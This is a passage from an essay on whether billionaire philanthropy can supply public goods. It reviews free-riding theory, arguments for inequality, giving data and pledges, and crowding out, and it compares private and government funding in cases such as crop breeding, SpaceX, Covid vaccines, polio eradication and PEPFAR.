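The inventor with $1,000 gave $500 to the lake. Suppose a second neighbour also makes $1,000. Each now relies partly on the other's gift, so each gives only $333 and the lake gets $667. With five such people, including the inventor, each gives $167 and the lake gets $833. The four extra people have $4,000 between them but add only $333 to the lake's total. If the five could sign a binding contract, each would choose to give $500, the lake would get $2,500, and all five would be better off.

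Their problem is the one the households behind the river bank had, with more money involved. A rich person can act without other people's agreement only if nobody else is expected to pay. Once several people could plausibly fund a project, each has a reason to wait. Olson noticed that this could happen even in a privileged group where every member would gain from paying the full cost, because each might wrongly assume that someone else would pay. He thought it unlikely that they would all keep making this mistake forever. That is reassuring for a river bank but not for a vaccine during an epidemic, when a year's delay matters a great deal.

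Rich funders have some advantages over a crowd, at least while there are only a few of them. Five people can meet in one room, see who has paid, and match one another's gifts or pledge money on condition that others do too.

### Does this make inequality a good thing?

Some economists have used the model to argue for inequality itself. The best-known version, *In praise of inequality* (de Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997), starts from the neutrality result that if everyone gives and has the same tastes, everyone ends up with the same utility however unequal their incomes are. Redistribution then seems to make no difference, but the paper proves that society can do better by making incomes so unequal that only the rich pay for the public good.

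Suppose each of the ten neighbours starts with $100, and we take $9.09 from each of nine and give it to the tenth. By the neutrality result, lake spending and everyone's private consumption stay the same, because the nine lose exactly what they were giving to the lake and now give nothing. If we then take another dollar from each of them, the tenth receives $9 and puts half of it into the lake. Each of the nine loses $1 but benefits from $4.50 more lake spending. This transfer from the poor to the rich makes everyone better off, raising the utility of each of the nine from 8,264 to 8,578 and the tenth's to 9,103.

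Group size matters here. With only two neighbours, the poorer one would lose $1 and gain only 50 cents of lake spending. That neighbour would be worse off, so the transfer would be an improvement only if the richer neighbour's gain outweighed the loss. Cornes and Sandler (2000), in *Pareto-Improving Redistribution and Pure Public Goods*, found that such transfers are more likely to benefit both givers and non-givers when there are many non-givers who value the public good highly.

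The result is mathematically correct, but it shows only that perfect equality is not the best distribution when a society relies on voluntary gifts, not how much inequality is best. In the lake example, the nine did best with about $56 each, and having $10 each was much worse for them. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, used two-person diagrams to show that the room for helpful inequality grows with people's taste for the public good. There is no such room if people want the good and private spending only in fixed proportions, or if one judges a society by the welfare of its worst-off member.

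Dasgupta (2009), in *Why Praise Inequality?*, took this further by showing that for any amount of inequality, there are possible preferences that make it too much. So without knowing people's preferences, nobody can rule out that moving a little more money from rich to poor would improve matters, however equal the society already is. This doesn't refute the 1997 result, which concerns exact equality, but no real society is close to exact equality.

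He also showed that the result can fail completely if people get a warm glow from giving. Dasgupta and Kanbur (2008), in *Should Egalitarians Expropriate Philanthropists?*, give an example with two people who each value a dollar given by the other less than a dollar they give themselves. Suppose they value it half as much. If both have $100, each gives $40 and keeps $60. If one has $120 and the other $80, they still give $80 in total, but the richer one keeps $66.67 and the poorer one $53.33. Without the warm glow, changes in their gifts would have exactly offset the $20 transfer. With it, they end up unequally well off and the public good gets no more money. Exact equality is best in this example. Since most people probably get some satisfaction from giving, this is a serious weakness in the case for inequality.

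Another complication is that people give to more than one thing. Suppose one neighbour cares most about the lake and another about the library. If their incomes are similar, each may fund only their own favourite, and then gifts no longer cancel out a transfer between them. Itaya and Mizushima (2016), in *Should Income Inequality be Praised?*, found that making incomes more equal may then raise welfare, but that when incomes are so unequal that one person funds everything, more inequality can still raise it. They also found that if the rich care enough about the poor to give them money directly, taking income from the poorest achieves nothing, because the rich give it back.

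*Does Equal Income Maximize Social Welfare* (Itaya, Mizushima and Myles, 2025) revises the message of *In praise of inequality*, which Itaya and Myles wrote with a third economist. It shows that with several public goods, welfare can have one peak at an unequal distribution and another around equality. A society near equality might then lose from a small move in either direction, even if a much more unequal distribution were better. Which peak is higher depends on what people want, so the theory alone does not show which distribution is better.

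Dasgupta and Kanbur argue that a given amount of a public good is worth less in money to a poorer person. When one neighbour has $910 and the rest have $10, another dollar spent on the lake is worth a dollar to the rich neighbour but only about two cents to each of the others, who need the money more than they need cleaner water. Several rich givers may therefore benefit one another more than they benefit the poor. The poor still gain, but the gap in living standards, measured in dollars, can widen.

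Dasgupta and Kanbur ask whether a government should tax rich people less if they fund public goods. Their example is the banker Andrew Mellon, whom critics had accused of paying his taxes late. In 1937 he decided to build the National Gallery of Art in Washington and gave it his own collection, and the Roosevelt administration lowered its tax demands. Many people have suspected a deal. Taxing Mellon in full and giving the money to the poor might have meant a smaller gallery, but Dasgupta and Kanbur point out that public goods can also make a dollar of private income more valuable to a poor person. A clean lake, for example, is more useful to someone who can afford a day off to swim in it. They conclude that the general case for taxing the rich less because of their gifts is doubtful. They do not deny that the gifts do good, or that a tax break can be a sensible way to encourage them.

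## Do the very rich give in the way the argument assumes?

Friedman argues that billionaires would pay for ageing research because a cure is worth more to them than it costs. Real billionaires may give less than this argument predicts, or may want things that other people don't. Experiments, giving records and surveys offer some evidence, but few researchers have managed to study billionaires directly.

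### Richer players in small games

Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, had 240 people play an online game in groups of four. Two players in each group started with £20 and two with £10. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay nothing, 75p or £1.50 into a common fund. If the fund reached £30, everyone kept the money they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, each player had a 50% chance of losing that money.

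The poorer players paid in 62.3% of their money on average, and the richer players 47.6%, though the richer players still paid in more pounds. The poorer players' payments differed more between groups that reached the target and groups that failed. A poorer player paid about £2.80 more in successful groups than in failed ones, and a richer player about £1.80 more.

The rules may explain part of this. Four payments of £7.50 make £30, and the experimenters had checked that everyone knew this average. An equal split would have taken 75% of a poorer player's money and 37.5% of a richer player's. But when the experimenters asked beforehand what would be fair, the average answer was that richer and poorer players should give roughly the same share of their money, a little under 40%, which wouldn't have been enough to reach the target.

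Malthouse and colleagues found no sign that players gave differently depending on whether they had earned their starting money in an arithmetic test or won it in a lottery. But Friedman's hope that talented people will make better funders is about whether their projects succeed. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) tested something closer to this in *Social Dilemmas among Unequals*, varying how much money each player had and how much each player's contributions produced. Players did best when the more productive one also had more money, and cooperation soon collapsed when the less productive one had more. This supports Friedman only if people who make fortunes are also good at producing public goods, and the skill that made someone rich, such as selling books online, may not carry over to a field like biology.

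Inequality did more harm in an experiment by Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), reported in *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*. They put 240 students into groups of six with a shared target of €120. Five of the ten groups with equal money reached it, compared with two of the ten unequal groups. When players could announce what they intended to give, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal ones succeeded. The richer players in successful groups tended to give more early on, which narrowed the gap in wealth, whereas in the British game the gap was wider in the successful groups. With ten groups of each kind, the success rates are imprecise, but the experiment suggests that rich players help most when they give early and announce what they intend to give.

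No player in the British or German games could reach the target alone, so neither game tests the case that matters most to Friedman. Reuben and Riedl (2009) came closer in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* by giving one member of a group a return large enough to make contributing profitable regardless of what the others did, as it is for Olson's landowner. They also let players pay to punish free riders. Ordinary groups used punishment to raise everyone's contributions, but privileged groups were much less able to do so. A rich member may start providing the good but leave the others less willing to add to it.

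The stakes in these games are small. The average bonus in the British game was £6.69, and Malthouse and colleagues say that people might behave differently with more at risk. A bigger difficulty is that a player with £20 probably misses a pound about as much as a player with £10 does, since both have money outside the game, whereas Friedman's argument depends on a billionaire hardly missing a billion. The games can test whether being the richest person in a group makes people feel they should give a larger share, and it seems not to, but they can't test how people give when money hardly matters to them.

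Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017) used real differences in wealth in *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor, or Do They Just Have More Money?* They misdelivered envelopes in a Dutch city and counted how many the households passed on. Rich households passed on more. After accounting for the pressures of poverty and the greater value of a small sum to a poor family, the researchers found no difference in generosity. That fits Friedman's view that the rich give more because giving costs them less, but passing on an envelope of cash is very different from setting up a foundation.

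### What share of their wealth do they give?

Bezos, Friedman's main example, gave away about $629 million of Amazon stock in 2026 (John, 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). That was less than 0.2% of his $377 billion fortune, and less than a third of the $2 billion he would pay for an equal share of Friedman's ageing project.

He is fairly typical of the very richest. Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes* reprints Forbes figures that put the lifetime giving of the 400 richest Americans at $319 billion, or 4.6% of what they would own if they had given nothing. That total rose by $32 billion in a year, about half of one per cent of their wealth. Their wealth rose by $1.2 trillion in the same year, or about $37 for each extra dollar given.

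A few people do most of the giving. The 25 leading American donors had given $275 billion by the end of 2025, or 14% of their wealth, according to TBS's *America's most generous givers*. If nearly all of them are also among the 400, the other 375 have given roughly $44 billion, or about 1% of what they own. This is a rough estimate because the two counts may differ somewhat in date and membership. Elon Musk and the Google founder Larry Page, who together have more than $1 trillion, are not among the top 25 (ProPakistani, 2026). MacKenzie Scott, Bezos's former wife, has given away about 40% of her fortune. *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts* (Lake, 2026) puts her five-year total at $26.2 billion.

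These shares are a problem for the strong version of the argument, which depends on what typical billionaires do. If the owner of a fortune gives away 4.6% of it, leaving the fortune untaxed does more good than taxing it only if each dollar given does about 22 times as much good as a dollar of public spending, ignoring the effects of investing the rest. Many of these people will give much more when they die, and if the final share were 20%, the multiple would fall to five.

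Looking only at billionaires leaves out most giving by rich people. Altrata (2026), a firm that collects data on the wealthy, estimates that people worldwide with more than $30 million gave $250 billion in 2025, up 32% on 2022. Americans in this group gave $107 billion of that (Randall, 2026), several times what the fifty biggest donors gave. But somebody with $30 million can't pay for a large project alone, so they face the same free-riding problem as everyone else.

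### Promises to give

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's fortune during life or at death. By 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed it, according to *The Giving Pledge at 15* by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns for higher taxes on wealth.

It found that among living Americans who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had given away half their wealth. Signers may wait until they die to give, so those who have died are a fairer test. Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had given at least half, although executors were still settling some of the estates.

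Fast-growing fortunes make the promise harder to keep. Thirty-two of the 2010 signers were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or about 9% a year after whatever they gave. To keep a fortune like that from growing, its owner would have to give away another 9% of it each year.

The Giving Pledge organisation said that the institute had used incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations, according to Fortune (2025). The data may be incomplete, since some giving is private. But the complaint about foundations seems inconsistent with the institute's published figures, in which $164 billion of the $206 billion given by the 2010 signers went to private foundations. Another Fortune (2025) article reported that about a quarter of all signers had known donations of less than $1 million over ten years, though many rich people give quietly through their own foundations.

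Signing the Giving Pledge is also a poor guide to generosity. The investor George Soros never signed and has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). Peter Thiel, one of Friedman's five possible funders of ageing research, has been urging signers to withdraw (Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge*).

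Newer promises are much larger. The seven founders of Anthropic, an AI company that went public in November 2026, say they will give away 80% of their shares in it. Those shares are worth $112 billion at the offer price, five times what the fifty biggest American donors gave in 2025. But the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable" in its own filing (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. Anthropic has separately put shares worth about $74 billion into a fund for public benefit, but hasn't announced a timetable for spending it. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Pollard also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least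 $37 billion a year in intended giving.

Bezos's record is a reason to discount such sums until they are paid. In 2020 he pledged $10 billion for climate work by 2030, and his fund had granted about $2.4 billion by autumn 2026. It would have to make grants nearly five times as fast to meet that deadline. Musk's latest promise, to match one SpaceX share for each child with a government-backed investment account, is due in June 2027. Even if he keeps it, the shares will be the children's private property, so the gift won't supply a public good.

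Money that has left the donor may also take years to reach anyone. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, another Institute for Policy Studies report, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) found that the median American foundation with more than $1 billion paid out 5.1% of its assets in 2024, just above the legal minimum. Foundation investments grew by an estimated 12% that year. Donors also use donor-advised funds, accounts that give them an immediate tax deduction but have no legal deadline for passing the money on. Four of the largest sponsors of these funds held an average of $6.84 for every dollar they granted. The foundations of the 2010 Pledge signers paid out faster, at a median of 9.2% in 2023. Waiting can make sense if the money will do more good later, but it does little to provide public goods that people need now.

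### Where the money goes

Alexander's estimate that about a quarter of billionaire giving went to global health and development suggests that the rich fund things voters neglect. Other estimates give this less support. The Center on Philanthropy at Indiana University estimated in 2007 that American households with incomes above $1 million gave about 25% of their donations to education, 25% to health, 15% to the arts and about 4% to basic needs such as food and shelter. The consultancy Bridgespan found that only about a fifth of gifts of at least $10 million between 2000 and 2012 went to work on social change. Most of the rest went to institutions such as universities, hospitals and museums.

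The estimates are compatible, because a household earning $1 million is far less rich than a billionaire, and one or two donors can greatly change the billionaire average. Gates alone gave $3.7 billion to the Gates Foundation in 2025, a sixth of everything the top fifty donors gave, according to the Independent Tribune's *Top 50 Donors*. Buffett has given the same foundation tens of billions, and most of its work is in global health and development. Alexander's figure is therefore much better evidence of what Gates and Buffett fund than of what the next billionaire will fund.

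On the same list, Buffett gave $1.3 billion to family foundations, and Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Gates, left $3.1 billion to start a foundation for science and technology. Together with Gates's gift, these make up more than a third of the total, and the foundations will decide later exactly what the money pays for. Di Mento (2026), in *Philanthropy 50*, found that most of the fifty give to organisations they have known for years or even decades. Such loyalty is understandable, as when people give to their old university, but it is a poor way to find public goods that everyone else has overlooked.

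Universities produce public goods, above all published research, but they also provide degrees and dormitories, which mainly benefit the people who get them. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what share of elite giving funds public goods in the strict sense.

### Do the rich want what other people want?

The best-known survey of wealthy Americans, *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013), covered 83 people in the Chicago area with a median wealth of about $7.5 million. Of these, 35% thought the federal government should spend whatever is necessary to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87% of the general public. About 19% thought the government should see to it that everyone who wants work can find a job, compared with 68% of the public.

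The same people wanted the government to spend more on roads and bridges, scientific research and aid to education, but leaned towards cutting most other programmes. Roads and research are much closer to public goods than pensions or job guarantees are. This evidence, from a small sample of 83 people in one city, suggests that the rich and the public disagree most about who should get what, which matters a lot for taxes but less for Friedman's ageing project.

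Nearly half of the top fifty's 2025 total came from 12 donors in technology, so their views matter more than those of most rich people. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They were liberal on redistribution, social questions and trade but conservative on regulation, especially of employers, which is an unusual combination among rich Americans. A technology billionaire may therefore be willing to pay for a vaccine but oppose the rules that other people want for the company that made the money.

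More recent work on the rich in general points the other way on redistribution. In *Wealthy Americans and Redistribution*, Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2023) asked people in roughly the top 5% by income or wealth to divide earnings between two strangers. The wealthy participants accepted larger gaps than other Americans did.

None of these researchers surveyed a meaningful number of billionaires, so what billionaires spend has to serve as a guide. Musk spent at least $474 million backing Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections, according to John, about three-quarters as much as Bezos gave to charity that year. Roughly half of American voters wanted the opposite result, whereas few people oppose a cure for ageing.

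### Does private money add to public money?

Even a well-chosen gift adds less than its full amount if other funders respond by paying less, which economists call crowding out. Real donors cut back less than the neighbours in the lake model, but estimates of how much they cut back vary widely.

Kingma (1989) found that each extra dollar of government money for American public radio reduced private donations by about 13.5 cents. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 charities and put the loss at about 75 cents. Most of that loss came from charities cutting back on fundraising once they had a grant, so donors weren't carefully adjusting their gifts as the model assumes. De Wit and Bekkers (2017) pooled hundreds of estimates in *Government Support and Charitable Donations*. A dollar of government support reduced giving by 64 cents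 on average in experiments, but was associated with a 6-cent increase in studies of actual donations. The experiments isolate the effect more cleanly, while the real-world studies also capture other effects, such as a grant persuading donors that a charity is sound.

The argument for private wealth depends more on the opposite effect, in which governments withdraw when rich people step in. Economists have studied this much less. Becker and Lindsay (1994), in *Does the Government Free Ride?*, found that donations to American public universities replaced state funding almost dollar for dollar. Heutel (2014), using charities' tax returns in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, also estimated that private gifts reduce government grants, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The results may differ because a legislature can easily cut the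 budget of a university it already funds after a large gift, but has nothing to cut when the gift pays for a project it never funded.

Foreign health aid, which includes private money, shows a similar pattern. *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (Lu and colleagues, 2010) estimated that each dollar of aid paid to a government reduced that government's own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14, while aid to non-governmental groups was associated with higher public spending. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) reanalysed the data and found that the estimated reduction depended heavily on a few outliers, so it is weak evidence that malaria donors are wasting their money.

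Tax breaks for giving reduce the public budget more predictably. The Institute for Policy Studies estimates that an American billionaire's gift can save the donor up to 74 cents per dollar in income, estate and capital gains taxes. At that maximum, a $1 billion gift to the donor's chosen cause leaves the government with $740 million less to spend on everything else. The loss is smaller if the donor would have avoided the taxes anyway.

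## Where has private money done better than governments, and where worse?

Even a gift that no other funder offsets can fail, because some public goods are far harder to buy than others. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compares three ways people's efforts can combine to produce a public good.

In a summation good, only the total contribution matters. A river bank is an example if anybody can add earth to any part of it. In a weakest-link good, the smallest effort sets the level. If each household has to raise its own stretch of the bank, the river comes over the lowest stretch, however high the rest is. In a best-shot good, the largest single effort sets the level. A flood siren is an example, because the whole village hears the loudest one and a quieter one adds nothing.

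A rich funder looks well suited to supplying best-shot goods, which need only one big effort. The same funder can't supply a weakest-link good, such as a flood wall, alone, because raising one stretch doesn't stop water from coming over the others. One fortune is also usually too small a part of the total to supply a summation good.

These predictions are an inference from the typology. Hirshleifer himself concluded that voluntary giving supplies weakest-link goods best and best-shot goods worst. A household that skimps on its own stretch floods itself, so it gains nothing by free riding. A best-shot good such as a siren needs only one funder, so everyone has a strong reason to wait for someone else to buy it. If the buyer picks a feeble one, the neighbours can't top it up. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* found the same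 pattern among players who moved in turn.

Money can sometimes fix a weak link, too. A complete bank was worth $200 to each household and cost each $100. If ninety-nine households have built and the last can't afford to, any neighbour gains by paying for the missing stretch. But paying won't help if the last household refuses to let the builders onto its land.

### Seeds, rockets and vaccines

A new crop variety is close to a pure best-shot good, because farmers in many countries can grow it once somebody has bred it. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation, which spends part of John D. Rockefeller's oil fortune, began working with the Mexican government to raise crop yields. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug joined the next year and spent nearly two decades developing short, sturdy wheat that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over. In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford foundations set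 up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, and Ford paid around $7 million for the buildings. Six years later the institute released IR8, a rice that yielded at least twice as much as traditional varieties if it got enough fertiliser and water. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, as part of what people call the Green Revolution.

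Governments had a hand in nearly every step. The genes that made Borlaug's wheat short came from Norin 10, a variety bred at a Japanese public research station, and they reached him through Orville Vogel, a scientist at the US Department of Agriculture. Mexico and the Philippines provided land. India's government imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966, subsidised fertiliser and bought farmers' grain at guaranteed prices, all of which cost far more than the foundations ever spent on breeding. So the case fits the prediction, but only for the seeds. Foundations paid for the best shot, and taxpayers paid the larger bill for using it. (Farmers and neighbours also paid in drained wells and polluted water, which neither the foundations nor the governments had budgeted for.)

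The Gates Foundation's clearest success is similar. Drug companies had little interest in a vaccine against meningitis A, because the people who caught it lived in some of Africa's poorest countries. In 2001 the foundation put up $70 million to develop one. The Serum Institute of India made it for less than 50 cents a dose, African countries began using it in 2010, and the disease has almost disappeared from the region.

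Falcon 9, the main rocket of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, allows a more direct comparison of cost. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) estimates what the same rocket would have cost the agency, by putting its technical details into a cost model based on past government projects. The estimate was $3.977 billion under NASA's usual way of working and $1.695 billion under a more commercial one, as Cowing (2011) reported in *NASA Study*. SpaceX spent just over $300 million in four and a half years, according to Musk in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, and NASA checked the figure.

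NASA's usual method would therefore have cost about 13 times as much. The true ratio could be much smaller, since the model's database held no commercial projects and NASA had to extrapolate. Its staff later visited SpaceX to learn more, according to Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much*. The $300 million also leaves out the factory, the launch sites and the roughly $90 million SpaceX spent on the smaller Falcon 1 rocket, which gave it early experience. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap. About 60% of it comes from NASA's way of working, because the model's estimate falls by that much when it assumes commercial methods. A government could get some of that saving by buying rockets differently.

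In 2006 NASA agreed to share the cost of developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon cargo capsule, and it eventually paid $396 million. In December 2008, when SpaceX was nearly out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for twelve cargo flights. Musk had put about $100 million of his own money into the company, which kept it going through three failed launches in a row. An agency that answers to Congress might not have survived those failures. But without the public contracts, SpaceX would probably not exist today.

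Falcon 9 is also an awkward example of a public good. SpaceX charges for launches and uses the rocket to put up its own Starlink internet satellites. Everyone else gets only the knowledge that a booster can land and fly again for free.

In 2020 private and public funders faced the same emergency, the coronavirus pandemic. That March the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, the billionaire head of the payments company Stripe, decided in a five-minute call to pay for coronavirus research, according to Fortune (2023). They worried that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, was moving too slowly. They and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up a scheme called Fast Grants in ten days. The application form took less than half an hour to fill in, applicants heard back in about 48 hours, and 4,000 applications arrived in the first week. The scheme gave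 out a little over $50 million. Its donors included Musk and two of the five men in Friedman's ageing example, Yuri Milner and Eric Schmidt.

The founders later surveyed the scientists they had funded, and Cowen reported the results in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the money had sped it up by a few months. Grantees have reason to overstate the benefit to their own funder, so the real effect was probably smaller. Private institutions can also be slow to fund research. One grant went to SalivaDirect, a spit test developed at Yale, whose team couldn't get timely money from its own School of Public Health even though Yale, a private university, had an endowment of over $30 billion.

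The American government then moved quickly too. It launched Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme, on 15 May 2020 and committed about $18 billion by the end of the year, roughly 360 times what Fast Grants gave out. The money paid for large trials, and for factories to start making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. American regulators authorised their first Covid vaccine, from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, on 11 December, and Moderna's a week later.

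Warp Speed backed six main vaccines, which is a sensible way to buy a best-shot good when nobody knows which candidate will work best. If each candidate has an independent 30% chance of working, backing six instead of one cuts the chance of total failure from 70% to about 12%. Two of the six, from AstraZeneca and Sanofi, never received American authorisation. A small fund can't back this many candidates when each costs a billion dollars or more. Several billionaires could have paid the whole $18 billion, but none did. The Gates Foundation, which did more than most, had committed about $1.75 billion to the pandemic by December 2020.

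Private money also contributed to the vaccines. Two billionaire brothers, Thomas and Andreas Strüngmann, had largely funded BioNTech for years. Pfizer took no Warp Speed money for development, only an advance order worth $1.95 billion. The Strüngmanns invested in the hope of a return, which is the possibility Friedman raised about ageing research.

A best-shot good doesn't always need a rich person, either. Millions of Americans sent small donations to the March of Dimes, a charity, which paid for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine and the enormous trial that tested it in 1954. Olson would have expected such a large group to give almost nothing.

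### When one country can spoil it for everyone

Eradicating an infectious disease is the standard example of a weakest-link good, because every country has to eliminate it. Barrett explains in *Global Disease Eradication* how much vaccination that takes. If one infected person would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, the disease dies out once a share 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune. For polio, *R* is about 6, so about 83% of people must be immune. The disease survives if immunity stays below that level in even one country where it circulates.

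Barrett also shows that trust between countries may not be enough. As other countries vaccinate, each remaining country runs less risk of importing the disease, and so gains less from eliminating it at home. The last country to act weighs only its own benefit, although the whole world gains when it finishes. If its own benefit covers its cost, countries face a coordination problem in the strict sense, and a credible promise from the others is enough. If not, they face free riding, and somebody has to pay or press the last country to act.

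Governments eradicated smallpox, working through the World Health Organization (WHO). The disease killed between 300 million and 500 million people in the twentieth century. Foreign donors gave $98 million to the campaign against it, and countries where the disease was endemic spent $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. The last natural case was in 1977. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) estimated that the benefits were worth more than 400 times the cost.

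The campaign still came close to failing. WHO members passed its first budget by two votes, and in its first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Several private fortunes of the 1960s could have covered the donors' $98 million, and a rich person could hardly have found a better bargain, but none of their owners did so.

Private money has played a much larger part in the campaign against polio, which WHO members launched in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000. Rotary International, a club of business and professional people, raised money among its members from the start. The Gates Foundation had given roughly $5 billion by 2022, about a quarter of everything spent. Cases of paralysis from the wild virus have fallen from an estimated 350,000 a year to 52 in 2025, and two of the three wild strains are gone.

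The third is proving very hard to eradicate. Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases by 23 October 2026, twice its 2025 total, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan, the only other country where the wild virus is still endemic, had confirmed six by early October, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026). Herriman (2026), in *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, gives the 2025 figures as 21 for Afghanistan and 31 for Pakistan, so the virus has mostly shifted from one country to the other. Afghan officials blame the rise on the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan.

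More money would not easily remove these last polio cases. The Taliban have at various times barred vaccinators from going door to door, and gunmen in Pakistan have killed many of them. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination drive in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, which gave Pakistani parents good reason for suspicion, and some refuse to let vaccinators in. The campaign can still lose funding, though. *World Polio Day* (Levin 2026) reports that Britain is ending its direct funding.

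Polio's persistence is weak evidence that donors are worse than states at eradication, because governments have also paid most of the cost of fighting polio, and polio is a harder target than smallpox. *The challenging concept of eradication* (Caplan and Mamo, 2024) notes that smallpox always produced a distinctive rash, whereas about 70% of polio infections cause no symptoms and fewer than 1% cause paralysis. Health workers could therefore find every smallpox outbreak and vaccinate around it, but polio can circulate for months before a child is paralysed. The cheap oral polio vaccine can also, very rarely, cause the disease, and governments today are less willing to make vaccination compulsory.

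The Carter Center, a private charity founded by the former president Jimmy Carter, has come close to eradicating guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from dirty drinking water. The campaign it leads, funded by governments as well as private donors, has cut cases from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024. There is no vaccine or drug, so the campaign relies on water filters, persuasion and volunteers in thousands of villages. In 1995 Carter negotiated a ceasefire in Sudan's civil war so that health workers could get in, which took the standing of a former head of state and not just money.

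### When only the total counts

Treating HIV is mostly a summation problem. Every patient needs pills every day for life, and each extra dollar treats roughly as many people as the last. (The pills themselves are private goods, but treated patients rarely pass on the virus, and that benefits everybody.)

In January 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS abroad, and Congress agreed. The programme, PEPFAR, is a very large exception to the argument, which Klaas attributes to defenders of billionaires, that voters won't let their governments spend huge sums on one disease in poor countries. In sub-Saharan Africa the number of people on HIV treatment grew from nearly none to about 21 million by 2023, while yearly deaths fell from about 2.2 million to 390,000 (CIDRAP, *PEPFAR funding cuts will lead to up to 74,000 excess HIV deaths*). Other governments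 and the patients' own countries paid for part of this. *Assessing PEPFAR's Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV* (Kates, Crown and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate that PEPFAR has saved 26 million lives.

Private giving for HIV was roughly $700 million a year around 2020, according to Funders Concerned About AIDS, a network that tracks such grants. That was about a tenth of what the American government was spending on HIV abroad. But private bodies also helped in ways that didn't depend on how much they gave. In 2003 the Clinton Foundation negotiated with makers of generic drugs to bring the price of a year's treatment below $140, so the same public money could buy more treatment.

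The American government then abruptly withdrew much of its support. On 20 January 2025 the new Trump administration froze foreign aid, and it sent stop-work orders to PEPFAR clinics. In March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the end of 83% of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency. The administration later dissolved the agency.

Spending fell by less than these announcements suggest. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, found that USAID's outlays fell from $32.5 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $25.0 billion in 2025, a drop of 23%. New commitments fell by 43%, and commitments of humanitarian aid by 62%. Much of the money spent in 2025 came from earlier commitments, so the drop in new ones is a better guide to later spending.

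How many people died is much harder to say.

| Source of the estimate | Who it covers | Extra deaths | How the researchers reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Development (2025) | People helped by American health and humanitarian aid, 2025 | 500,000 to 1 million | Multiplied the money cut by lives saved per dollar |
| Brooke Nichols's team at Boston University | People with HIV in over 50 countries, first year | About 180,000 | Modelled what happens when patients lose treatment |
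| A study in the *Lancet* | Everyone helped by USAID, up to 2030 | Over 14 million | Projected forward from USAID's past effect on death rates |
| Dean Karlan's team | HIV patients in part of Zambia, by April 2026 | 625 | Counted deaths and compared two groups of provinces |

The Center for Global Development's method is the easiest to follow. Its researchers assumed that American aid saves one life for every $3,457 spent on health and every $17,837 spent on humanitarian relief. Health spending in 2025 was about $3.1 billion below the 2024 level, which implies about 900,000 deaths. Humanitarian spending was $1.9 billion lower, which implies about 109,000 more. Using 2023 as the baseline halves the total to about 510,000. The method also assumes that officials cut good and bad programmes alike and that nobody else replaced the lost funding. The researchers called any such figure "guesswork"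 until somebody collected data on the ground.

In April 2026 they concluded that deaths in the 2025 fiscal year were probably much lower than they had forecast, with the possible exception of deaths in humanitarian emergencies. As many as 3.7 million people may have lost PEPFAR-supported treatment early in 2025, but coverage had roughly recovered by the end of September. The administration had let many services resume, and some affected countries, above all South Africa, had paid for other services themselves. The Lancet projection, which UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths* summarises, runs to 2030 and assumes that the cuts continue, so it could still be wrong if Congress reverses them.

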